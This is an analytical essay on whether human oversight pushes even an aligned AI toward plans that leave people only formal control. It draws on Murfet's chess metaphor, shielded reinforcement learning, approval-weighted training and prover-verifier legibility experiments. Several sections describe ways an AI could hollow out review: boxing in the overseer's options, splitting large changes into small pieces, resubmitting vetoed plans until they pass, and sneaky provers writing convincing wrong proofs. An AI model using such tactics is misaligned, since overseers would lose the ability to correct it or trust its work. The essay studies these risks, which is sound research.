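# How oversight changes the plans an aligned AI considers

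## The chess example and the argument drawn from it

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system does and correct or stop it when they think it is going wrong. Businesses rely on oversight to catch mistakes. Safety researchers also want it for the harder case in which the AI is more capable than the people checking it and may have acquired goals nobody meant to give it. Most research on oversight is about whether people will catch the errors. Researchers have written far less about whether an AI comes to favour different plans when people can approve or override them, and whether those plans leave people with more or less say.

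In a short post, *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet used an imaginary chess game to argue that oversight biases an AI's plans. He argued that the effort to do the task well works against this bias, and that people may end up with less real influence as a result, even if the AI is aligned.

### Oversight in everyday use

Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is a familiar example. It writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. To fix a failing test, it might propose to edit two files and then rerun the test, and it would stop three times to wait for the user's approval.

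The user here is an overseer, meaning the person who checks an AI's work, perhaps with help from tools or other AIs, and may correct it. An overseer intervenes by refusing a command, or by restricting, penalising, vetoing or replacing what the AI would otherwise do. Developers also intervene earlier, during training, when they reward the outputs that human judges prefer. An aligned AI is one that pursues what the people it serves want. Whether that includes their wish to stay in control is an important and disputed question.

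Step-by-step approval works only while the overseer can tell a good step from a bad one. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided, for example by splitting a task into parts small enough to check. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe scalable oversight more broadly, as techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee more capable ones. They mention giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having several strong AIs debate, but caution that these approaches might not scale to superhuman systems.

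A companion report to the same document covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. In it, Casper and colleagues observe that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so human decisions have to come at points chosen according to how risky and how reversible an action is. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator worked roughly this way. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it was on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk operations.

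All of this favours work that a person can follow. A plan is checkable if its overseer can reliably judge whether it is correct, so checkability depends on who the overseer is. An experienced engineer can check a database change that a hobbyist can only approve on trust.

### The game

In Murfet's game, an AI plays White against a team of one human and one AI playing Black. The human rolls a die and, on a six, may either move the queen or pass. On any other roll, the AI partner moves and can use any piece, including the queen. The human wants to win and tells the AI partner to put winning above all else.

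Suppose the AI plays much better than the human and has found a sequence of three Black moves that wins a rook. The chance that no six comes up during those three turns is (5/6)³, or about 58%. In the other 42% of cases, the human gets at least one of the turns and may move the queen off the square the sequence depends on. An AI that plans well will allow for this, much as it allows for White's replies. It will tend to choose sequences that still work if the human moves the queen. It may also arrange Black's own pieces so that the queen has few moves available and the human can do little to disrupt the plan.

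Boxing in the queen has a drawback, because it is Black's strongest piece and the AI can use it too. The manoeuvre makes sense only if the human's likely blunders would do more harm than the queen's lost mobility. It would be foolish with a partner of nearly equal strength. Murfet expects the tension between winning and leaving the human a meaningful part to grow as the gap in ability widens.

The die represents a difference in speed, because an AI system acts many times in the world for each time a person does. One commenter suggested giving the human every sixth turn instead, which would keep the speed difference but remove chance. Murfet replied that some randomness also seemed to him a meaningful aspect of how people intervene in AI systems. He does not say what the queen represents, but it is most naturally read as the part of the work that people still have a say over, which is narrow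 (one piece of sixteen) but powerful enough to decide the game. A permission prompt in a coding assistant is similar, since the user approves or refuses single commands and one refusal can stop a whole plan.

### Formal and effective control

Boxing in the queen breaks no rule. On a six the human may still make any legal queen move, but there are few of them and none changes much. Murfet describes this as a gap between *de jure* control, the right to intervene, and *de facto* control, the power to change the outcome by intervening. He adds that we might accept a queen that got stuck in the normal course of play, but would resent a partner who had engineered it. The two positions can look identical on the board, so anyone who wanted to detect the effect in a real system would need to know why the AI chose its plan, as well as how much room the plan left for people to change the outcome.

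*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies to AI a 1997 economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. The model draws a similar distinction between formal authority, which means being entitled to decide, and real authority, which means being able to get the choice one wants carried out. In it, an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal has both the right to overrule the agent and the knowledge needed to use that right. The principal may even do better by staying uninformed, since this amounts to a credible promise not to interfere. The model is therefore a formal precedent for the idea that oversight can reduce performance. But this happens because the agent has preferences of its own and puts in less effort when the principal may overrule it, so the result does not carry over to an AI that shares the principal's aims.

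*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same economics to AI decision support. It points out that a system can also gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep formal sign-off. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. They warn that the checkpoint may otherwise become ceremonial.

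Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Every tester had full formal control over whether to approve it, but only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

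These numbers come from a vendor, which published them to justify handing the approvals to an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. A bigger limitation for Murfet's argument is that nothing in the study suggests the assistant did anything to make the testers inattentive. They seem to have just got used to clicking. Fatigue could therefore also explain any loss of effective control in practice, and evidence for Murfet's mechanism would have to rule it out.

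Approving fewer actions by hand doesn't always mean having less control. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they push back much more while the approach is still open. Casper and colleagues cite other Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

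*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. It explicitly does not require control over the AI itself. By that definition, a human who set the goal of winning, and whose team reliably wins, may be in control even with the queen shut in a corner. Effective control, as used here, is narrower, and the same human has lost it because nothing they do with the queen now affects the result.

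### The five premises

Murfet never sets out his argument step by step. The nearest he comes is a footnote that gives scalable oversight as the practical case, since there developers constrain AI systems to outputs that people can verify. "This bias in the space of possible plans creates a kind of pressure," he writes, and it is one "against which the optimisation pressure of task performance must push." With the rest of the post, and with the intermediate steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

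1. Oversight favours plans that people can check or correct.
2. This lowers the task performance that an AI can attain.
3. Optimising for the task therefore pushes towards plans in which human input matters less.
4. This holds even for an aligned AI.
5. More intervention strengthens the effect.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the footnote. The "space of possible plans" is easier to work with as a plan set, meaning the plans an AI generates and compares before choosing one. A veto removes a plan after the AI has proposed it, while training on human approval can stop the AI from generating plans of that kind at all. Task performance means how well the AI does the assigned task, regardless of how much say people had in it.

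The reasoning behind premise 2 is that if oversight rules out some plans, the best remaining plan cannot be better than the best of the full set, and it will be worse whenever people could not check the top plan. This assumes that the AI would have found the top plan and carried it out correctly without help. An overseer who catches real mistakes improves the result, so the premise holds only if the losses from ruling out plans outweigh these gains.

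Oversight can slow down work with coding assistants, but that is not quite the drawback premise 2 describes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every file write and command cannot start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's later announcement reports that, among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). Those users may differ from the others in more than this one setting. Even if the whole gain came from removing the prompts, it could be due to less time spent waiting. Premise 2 requires that the assistant settle for a worse plan because a person has to be able to check it.

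The chess game illustrates premise 3, on which the argument mostly depends. An AI could reduce the harm oversight does to its performance without reducing the overseer's influence. The Black AI could steer for simple positions in which even a weak player's queen moves do some good, or it could explain its plan so that the human stops disrupting it. The rules of the game do not mention talking, but a coding assistant can certainly explain itself. Premise 3 therefore needs a reason why optimisation would tend towards shrinking the overseer's influence when it could instead improve the overseer's contribution. In the game, the reason is that the human plays badly and the AI cannot change that.

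In discussing premise 4, Murfet deliberately avoids talk of deception. The AI need not hide anything or have any purpose besides winning for the team. A weaker player's interventions are a source of error in the task, and a good planner corrects for errors. A commenter objected that an aligned partner would leave the human some control, because the human evidently wants to play as well as to win. Murfet replied that he was still a bit confused about this and not fully convinced that he knew how to count human agency as part of "winning". Another commenter asked whether people should keep control even after AIs are completely aligned. Murfet answered that it is probably impossible to know whether alignment is complete. If learning machines in general exert an "emergent pressure" that leaves people with only formal control, "not due to malign intent", then even a small gap in alignment becomes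 more worrying. This worry is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than premise 4 because it concerns AIs that are almost aligned.

Premise 5 rests on Murfet's remark that the effects may be hard to mitigate because our interventions tend to enhance them. The footnote on pressure is attached to this remark, so he apparently means it as the explanation. The implied loop would be self-reinforcing: people notice that their corrections have less effect and add more checks, the checks bias the plans further, and the task then exerts more counterpressure. However, Murfet does not spell out this loop, and the footnote supports only the first pass through it. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, as suggesting limits to human control over more capable systems.

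The post contains no proof or experiment. When a commenter proposed changes to the rules, Murfet replied that the game is a metaphor, not a toy model. He said he picked its ingredients to illustrate features of the full picture, and that chess might be the wrong choice for isolating the phenomenon and studying it mathematically. In a separate reply, he said he is more interested in "human inferiority as a pattern", which learning machines pick up and which then indirectly shapes their computations. This idea is broader than the five premises, because a system trained on records full of human error might learn to discount what people tell it even if nobody had ever overseen its work.

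## How oversight changes which plan is best

Murfet uses "pressure" on an AI's plans as a metaphor and gives no way to measure it. The metaphor can be made exact in more than one way using the mathematics of optimisation, and the version that fits a given case depends on when the overseer intervenes in the planning process.

### Where in the planning process oversight acts

An AI that plans comes up with candidate plans, ranks them, and carries out the one it ranks highest. Oversight can act on any of these steps.

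Suppose a coding assistant has to speed up a slow web page. The best fix is to reorganise the database, but the person reviewing the work cannot judge database changes. The database may then stay as it is for any of three reasons. If developers trained the assistant on the approval of similar reviewers, it may never think of the reorganisation. It may consider the reorganisation but rank it below a more familiar fix because it expects the reviewer to refuse. Or it may propose the reorganisation and the reviewer may refuse.

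In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI would try to take over the world. One condition is that its search for plans includes plans for doing so. He contrasts two cases in which a plan never comes up. Someone sent out for coffee doesn't consider seizing world power to make sure of getting it, but loses nothing by overlooking the idea, because they would reject it at once. A sociopath who feels no guilt might fail to think of robbing an elderly neighbour, which is a mistake by his own standards because the robbery would be worthwhile to him.

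The same distinction applies to an aligned AI with harmless plans. If oversight stops it from generating some of them, its task performance suffers only if it would have ranked one of the missing plans first. An overseer can't easily tell whether this has happened, because they see only what the AI proposes.

Carlsmith also notes that an AI may never consider a plan partly because the plan is too bad to be worth thinking about. Oversight that lowers a plan's ranking can therefore also keep the AI from generating it. If reviewers always refuse database changes, the assistant has little reason to work them out, and it might not return to them even after the reviewers have left.

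Experiments with simple reinforcement learning systems, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, show that the timing of oversight matters even when the rule stays the same. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added a "shield", a program that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing the chosen action only if it is unsafe. It also takes an action's later effects into account. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to two litres flow in each second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

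Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared using a shield from the start of training with adding it afterwards. In one task, the agent had to drive a car as close as possible behind another without crashing. The average cost of a run (lower is better) was 6,912 when the agent trained with the shield and 11,371 when they added the shield after training. They explain that an agent trained with the shield learns a nearly optimal way of driving within the rule, while an agent trained without it may learn an unsafe way of driving that the shield then keeps interrupting. When they tuned the late shield's replacement actions for low cost, the cost fell by only 5%, and the shield had to step in 29% more often.

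These are small control problems, and an automatic shield applies its rule far more consistently than a human reviewer would. But the result suggests that much of the performance lost under oversight can come from the agent's failure to plan for it. An agent that takes its overseer into account does better at the task, so training for task performance will tend to favour agents that do so. Murfet's premise 3 requires this, but it also requires that taking the overseer into account means leaving them less influence, which the driving task doesn't test.

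### When a rule forbids some plans

The simplest kind of oversight forbids every plan that the overseer can't check. Let P be the full set of plans, C the checkable ones, and V(x) the value of plan x for the task. The cost of oversight is the gap between the best plan in P and the best in C:

cost of oversight = (highest V in P) − (highest V in C)

The cost can't be negative, since C is part of P. Like premise 2, the formula assumes that the AI never misses the best plan open to it.

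Many rules can be tightened or loosened by degrees. Suppose a reviewer can follow changes of at most k lines of code, and let V*(k) be the value of the best plan within that limit. The rule's Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the rate at which V*(k) rises as k increases. Economists call it a shadow price. For example, if the best plan within 200 lines is worth 80 and the best within 210 lines is worth 83, λ is about 0.3 per line. If the best plan overall needs only 150 lines, a 200-line limit makes no difference and λ is zero.

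λ is one exact meaning for Murfet's "pressure", since it measures how much the task would gain if the rule gave way a little. It can differ a lot from the total cost. If nothing between 200 and 999 lines improves on the best short plan, but a rewrite of 1,000 lines is far better, then λ at 200 lines is zero even though the cost of oversight is large.

A high λ also doesn't give the AI a way to loosen the rule. If the reviewer's limit is fixed, the AI can only pick the best plan of up to 200 lines. Premise 3 requires that some of the permitted plans affect the limit. One plan could send the reviewer so many small changes that they start approving larger ones with little scrutiny. Another could include documentation that helps the reviewer follow 300 lines properly. Both loosen the rule, but the documentation increases the reviewer's effective control, while the many small changes reduce it.

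An AI can also follow a rule without serving the rule's purpose. Carlsmith discusses a worry called the "nearest unblocked neighbor," in which an AI with a firm constraint against lying might mislead people in a way that falls just outside its own definition of a lie. In the code example, the AI could split the 1,000-line rewrite into five 200-line pieces. The reviewer could follow each piece, but nobody would judge the whole. An aligned AI might do this too if it thought the limit applied to the size of each piece.

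Something similar happens in much simpler systems. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shields which act only when an agent is about to do something unsafe can leave the system oscillating at the edge of the safe region, because the agent's learned policy keeps steering it towards the unsafe region and the shield keeps turning it back. This is a very literal case of Murfet's pressure, though it arises because the agent did not learn to plan with the shield.

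#### Two exceptions

A rule doesn't limit how well an agent can do if it leaves the best plan available. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies the related question of when an agent that always obeys a rule can still learn what the best behaviour would be without the rule. Chen calls a supervisor that allows this "optimality-preserving". Most earlier methods ban an action in a given situation on every visit, so the agent never finds out what that action would have led to. Chen's supervisor decides whether to allow the action based on how the agent reached that situation.

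In one example, an agent must get from the top left of a four-by-four grid to the bottom right without moving right twice in a row. An agent that has just moved right into a square can't move right again, but it can if it enters the same square from below. Chen proves that a supervisor enforcing a rule preserves optimality if and only if the rule "covers" the environment, meaning that for every square except the goal, and for every move, some permitted route reaches that square and then makes that move. A second rule, which allows a move right only immediately after a move down, fails this test. No downward move leads into the top row, so the agent never learns what moving right along it would achieve. The test requires a fully known environment with no randomness.

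An optimality-preserving rule lets the agent learn the best plan but may forbid the agent to carry it out. If the task is just to take the shortest route, the agent can do so under both of Chen's rules, because alternating down and right reaches the goal in six moves and breaks neither rule. If the goal were instead at the right-hand end of the top row (a variation not in Chen's paper), the best route would be three moves to the right. The rule against consecutive right moves would make the agent take five moves, but the agent could still learn that three would have been enough.

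Murfet's argument therefore makes the rule that preserves optimality the more worrying one. An AI that knows of a better plan but is forbidden to use it can work out exactly how much worse the rule makes its performance on the task. If it had never learned of that plan, it would see no gain in getting around the rule.

The other exception is an AI that searches imperfectly. With limited time, it may do better if a rule keeps it away from poor options. Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents with a shield did at least as well as agents without one in all their tasks, and usually learned faster. In the water tank task, both kinds of agent reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much faster. In an Atari submarine game, the shield did not affect performance.

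Some of that speed came from getting more feedback per step, not from narrowing the search. Whenever the shield corrected an action in the grid tasks, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for as many as four if it had submitted a ranking of three. The rules also mostly removed actions that were bad for the task anyway, since crashes lost points. A rule against uncheckable plans is different because it can remove very good plans.

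### When approval is a matter of degree

Reviewers usually approve some kinds of plans more often than others, rather than banning any kind outright. An AI trained or filtered on their decisions will shift towards the kinds they favor. A standard result about training language models can be used to calculate this shift.

Developers often train an existing model further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces plan x, let V(x) be the plan's reward, and let b, the "temperature", set the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each plan a probability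 proportional to p(x)·exp(V(x)/b). Lowering b makes high-reward plans more likely and lets the model move further from its original behavior.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for the complete course of an agent's actions. Call the distribution above the target, and let Z be the sum of p(x)·exp(V(x)/b) over all plans. For any distribution q that training might produce, the expected reward minus the penalty can be rearranged into

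b·log Z − b·(KL divergence of q from the target)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals the target, so the target is the optimum.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives the same weighting formula for whole sequences of actions, so it suits plans. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula takes the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic test of correctness.

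When the reward comes from human preferences, approval and value are one number. Murfet's argument needs them apart. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) suggests how to do this, because it derives the formula from Bayes' rule: p(x) is a prior belief, and the assumption that the output is optimal serves as evidence that updates it. Approval can then be a second piece of evidence. If a(x) is the probability that the overseer approves plan x, and approval and value count as independent evidence, the weight of a plan becomes

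p(x) · a(x) · exp(V(x)/b)

Suppose the AI picks plans with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(V(x)/b), the reviewer approves each with probability a(x), and the AI picks again after every refusal. The approved plans then follow exactly the distribution the formula gives.

If the original model was equally likely to produce two plans, and the first has an approval probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9, then at equal value the second has nine times the weight. The weights are equal when exp(difference in value / b) equals 9, so the first plan's value must be higher by b·ln 9, or about 2.2b. If b is 1 and plans are scored out of ten, the first plan must score about 2.2 points higher to be produced as often as the second. "Pressure" therefore has a second exact meaning, which is the extra value a plan needs to make up for low approval. An outright ban is the extreme case, because a plan with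 an approval probability of zero has no weight whatever its value.

The handicap shrinks as optimisation gets stronger. At a temperature of b = 0.1, it is only 0.22 points. If the rarely approved plan is one point better than the other, it would then make up more than 99.9% of the plans that get through, even though the reviewer refuses it nine times out of ten, because the AI would keep proposing it until it passed. The reviewer's formal control stays the same while their effective control nearly vanishes, and the cause is stronger optimisation for the task, much as in premise 3. But the result depends on unlimited resubmission to a reviewer who decides afresh each time. A reviewer who remembered the first refusal and stood by it would keep their influence.

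The way approval enters training also matters. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent optimises only its immediate reward, which includes an added term for the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Under the weighting formula, a plan whose approval score is one point lower would need one more point of value to match, however strong the optimisation. According to *MONA*, the agent is likely to learn only those ways of affecting the future that make sense to the overseer, even if it can understand and reason about others. Of the three points of action, the method therefore works on which plans the agent comes to prefer.

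The formula also shows when approval lowers task performance. If refusals take no time, the average value of the approved plans minus the average value of all the plans the AI would have proposed equals the covariance of approval and value, divided by the average approval rate. Review therefore raises the average if reviewers tend to approve the better plans and lowers it if they tend to approve the worse ones. Premise 2 holds only if reviewers tend to approve the worse plans, which seems unlikely for an AI that still makes mistakes people can spot, but more plausible for one whose failures are rare and whose best plans are the hardest for people to follow.

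This is an ideal that real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. In the work it cites, the penalties let models earn more of the training reward for the same drift, but no more of the true reward that the training reward was meant to stand for. The figure of 2.2b is best read as one possible definition of "pressure" rather than a prediction for any particular system.

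### When the AI expects a veto

So far we have treated the reviewer's decisions as separate from the AI's evaluation of its plans. An AI that can predict those decisions will include them in its calculation, as the Black AI does with the human's queen moves. Suppose a vetoed plan is worth 0 and the AI may submit only one plan. The numbers are again invented.

| Plan | Value if carried out | Chance of a veto | Expected value |
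|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| B | 7 | 10% | 6.3 |
| C | 9 | 10% | 8.1 |

Without oversight, the best plan is A. With oversight, an AI that ignored the reviewer would still submit A and get 5 on average, while one that takes the reviewer into account submits C and gets 8.1. Oversight then reduces the average result by 1.9 instead of 5. The reviewer can change the outcome without ever vetoing a plan, so a record of approvals and refusals would understate their influence.

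Plan C could get its low veto rate in different ways. The AI might have written a clear explanation that led the reviewer to understand the plan and rightly approve it. Or it might have left the reviewer nothing to decide, for example by making the change in such small steps that by the time anyone looks, undoing it would be worse than keeping it. The table would be the same in both cases. An AI that cares only about task value has no reason to prefer either version, so optimising for the task doesn't by itself push towards less human influence.

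The AI's choice depends on how much effort each version takes. If writing the explanation takes effort and lowers C's value from 9 to 8.5, the explained version is worth 7.65 and the AI will choose the version that leaves nothing to decide. If arranging the work that way takes the extra effort instead, the AI will explain. Premise 3 therefore depends on the empirical claim that getting round an overseer usually takes less effort than informing them. The claim holds by construction in Murfet's game, where explanation isn't an option. With a reviewer who can read and ask questions, either could take less effort. Developers can also change what each version is worth, for instance by refusing work that comes without an explanation.

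The example also assumes that vetoes fall on good and bad work alike. Suppose instead that plan A succeeds half the time, with a value of 24, and otherwise does damage, with a value of −4. Its average value is still 10. If the reviewer vetoes exactly the failures, review raises that average to 12. An AI that cares about the task then has a reason to submit A and to keep the reviewer well informed. So it has an incentive to avoid human input only to the extent that the reviewer's interventions are mistaken.

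Allowing a second attempt also reduces the push. If the AI may submit C after a veto of A, and the two decisions are independent, it can expect 5 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 9.05. The loss from oversight falls to 0.95, and the AI has reason to show the reviewer its best plan first. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly let their agents submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. But if the reviewer allows unlimited attempts, a plan that should be vetoed can eventually get through.

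### Does the gap grow as AI improves?

Murfet expects the tension to get worse as the AI pulls further ahead of the human. If we measure the tension by how much better the best plan is than the best checkable plan, it gets worse only if the best plans improve faster than the best checkable ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best plan an AI can find is worth 10 and the best checkable plan is worth 9. A better AI finds a plan worth 20. If its best checkable plan is worth 12, the gap between the two has grown from 1 to 8. If its best checkable plan is worth 19, the gap is still 1, but it has fallen from 10% of the best plan's value to 5%. If the best plan is itself checkable, there is no gap.

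As an AI becomes more capable, the gap between its best plan and the best plan its overseer can check is likely to grow where good plans depend on knowledge or judgement the overseer lacks. The AI will find more of these plans, while the overseer's ability to check them stays the same. The gap need not grow where checking a plan is much easier than finding one. For example, a person can confirm that a timetable has no clashes even if they couldn't have drawn it up, so a better scheduling AI improves the plans they can check as fast as any others. Greater capability may also make an AI better at explaining its plans, which would let the overseer check more of them, and better tools can also help overseers do this.

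Some tasks also have a best possible result, such as winning a chess game. If Black's AI became much stronger while White stayed the same, it could still win after a few careless queen moves, so it would have less reason to box the queen in. The human partner's interventions would do less damage even though the gap between the AI and the partner had widened. Murfet's expectation is more convincing if White improves as well, so that every wasted move still matters. The pressure he describes should therefore be strongest where AI systems compete with others about as capable as themselves.

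## What it costs to produce work that people can check

Grade-school mathematics is one of the few subjects in which researchers have measured how much accuracy a language model loses when people must be able to check its work. The problems have known answers, so researchers can score whether a solution is right separately from whether a reader can tell if it is right.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with correctness as the only goal. The model wrote out its working, or chain of thought, before each answer. As it got better at the problems, it began to solve each one in several ways and its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate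 than they had been with solutions from earlier in training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

Task performance and checkability do diverge here, as premise 2 requires. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so there was no overseer for the model to work around. Its working became unreadable because nothing in the training kept it readable. Murfet's premise 3 is the stronger claim that optimisation works against oversight already in place.

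### The prover-verifier game

To keep the working readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing each one is. The verifier stands in for a human overseer who is less capable than the AI. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. As the "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover it earns reward for wrong solutions that do. Each round of training has three steps:

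1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against that verifier. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. If a solution scores above the batch average, the prover gains by that margin when the solution fits the role and loses by it when it doesn't. Any other solution gets a fixed penalty.
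3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the training data for the next verifier.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to an answer of four gallons and $100 per flatmate instead of three gallons and $75.

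The game aims for completeness and soundness. It is complete if the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them, and sound if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. For an idealised version of the game, the researchers prove that both properties hold if and only if there is an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and the prover gives its best response. Real models only approximate this, so in practice the researchers look for high rates of correct and accepted solutions and a verifier that is hard to fool.

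Soundness matters for premise 1 because it separates plans that an overseer can check from plans that an overseer merely approves. In a variant of the game, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The researchers continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, yet its solutions scored well. So premise 1 currently overstates what oversight does, because approval favours checkable plans only if the overseer is hard to fool.

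### The legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no feedback on whether they were right. By the end of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the share of problems solved at 60% with checkability training and 80% without, a loss of about 20 percentage points known as the legibility tax.

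The tax doesn't by itself make the checkable model worse to use. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong answer loses c points if someone relies on it. Over 100 problems, the more accurate model is worth 80 − 20c if nobody checks its answers. The checkable model is worth 60 if its readers accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. It is therefore worth more when c is greater than 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good. This comparison is too favorable to the checkable model, because real readers make mistakes and can also catch some errors in less readable work. But premise 2 is about the result after corrections.

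The experiment may also overstate how much accuracy a model loses by being legible. The same model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the two shared weights. The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited its accuracy, and that a model could perhaps be legible with a smaller loss or none.

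The main test shows that people can follow the helpful prover's solutions, but not how well they can catch the errors of a sneaky prover trained to mislead them. The evidence on that comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired as they went. They caught fewer errors in later rounds, which is consistent with the sneaky prover's mistakes becoming subtler, but the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

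The researchers also varied the size of the verifier, which bears on Murfet's expectation that the tension grows with the gap in ability. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers were both weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, performance was strong but legibility was poor, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case. If the pattern is real, this method works within a range of overseer abilities, and the tension doesn't simply rise as the overseer gets weaker.

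### Separating the solution from its proof

One remedy is to let one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and have another turn the working into a readable proof. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tested it by training a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to solve grade-school problems with correctness as the only goal. They then kept this solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions.

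The translator also plays two roles against a smaller verifier. In the faithful role, it must write a convincing proof that ends in the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must write a convincing proof of a different one. The translator doesn't have to find the answer itself, so training it to be convincing should not make the system worse at mathematics.

On 1,024 test problems, the untrained base model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. Translation lowered the solver's score only slightly, to 56.9%. A single prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the older method got 22.3%.

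The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm from Kirchner and colleagues, and stopped running the older method after four rounds because the sneaky prover had stopped catching up. The single prover also wrote its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from the solver's full working. Kim and Lee say this missing reasoning could be another main cause of the tax. If so, a single model that thinks before it writes a proof might avoid much of the loss.

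The translator's answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases. However, the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require it to end with that answer, so the match shows that the translator reliably repeats the answer without showing that the proof supports it.

One of Kim and Lee's samples illustrates the problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains nearly the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader relying only on the written steps would have more reason to accept the wrong answer than the right one.

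Kim and Lee describe the later translations as shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. They showed that a translator can preserve accuracy on easy problems with small models. Removing the tax also requires the translator to make the work easier to check, which they have not yet shown.

A valid proof would still not show how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns the model's actual reasoning, from legibility, which lets a reader verify the solution however the model found it. Legibility is enough for an arithmetic problem, but a reviewer of a database change may need more. A proof that the change speeds up a web page doesn't show what else the change does, or whether the AI preferred it because it would be hard to undo.

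The remedy also works only if a readable justification exists. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but find hard to justify in words. An AI's best plan might also rest on patterns in a large amount of data that no short argument captures. A translator would then have to omit the real reasons for the plan or replace them with others.

### Reasoning in a language people can read

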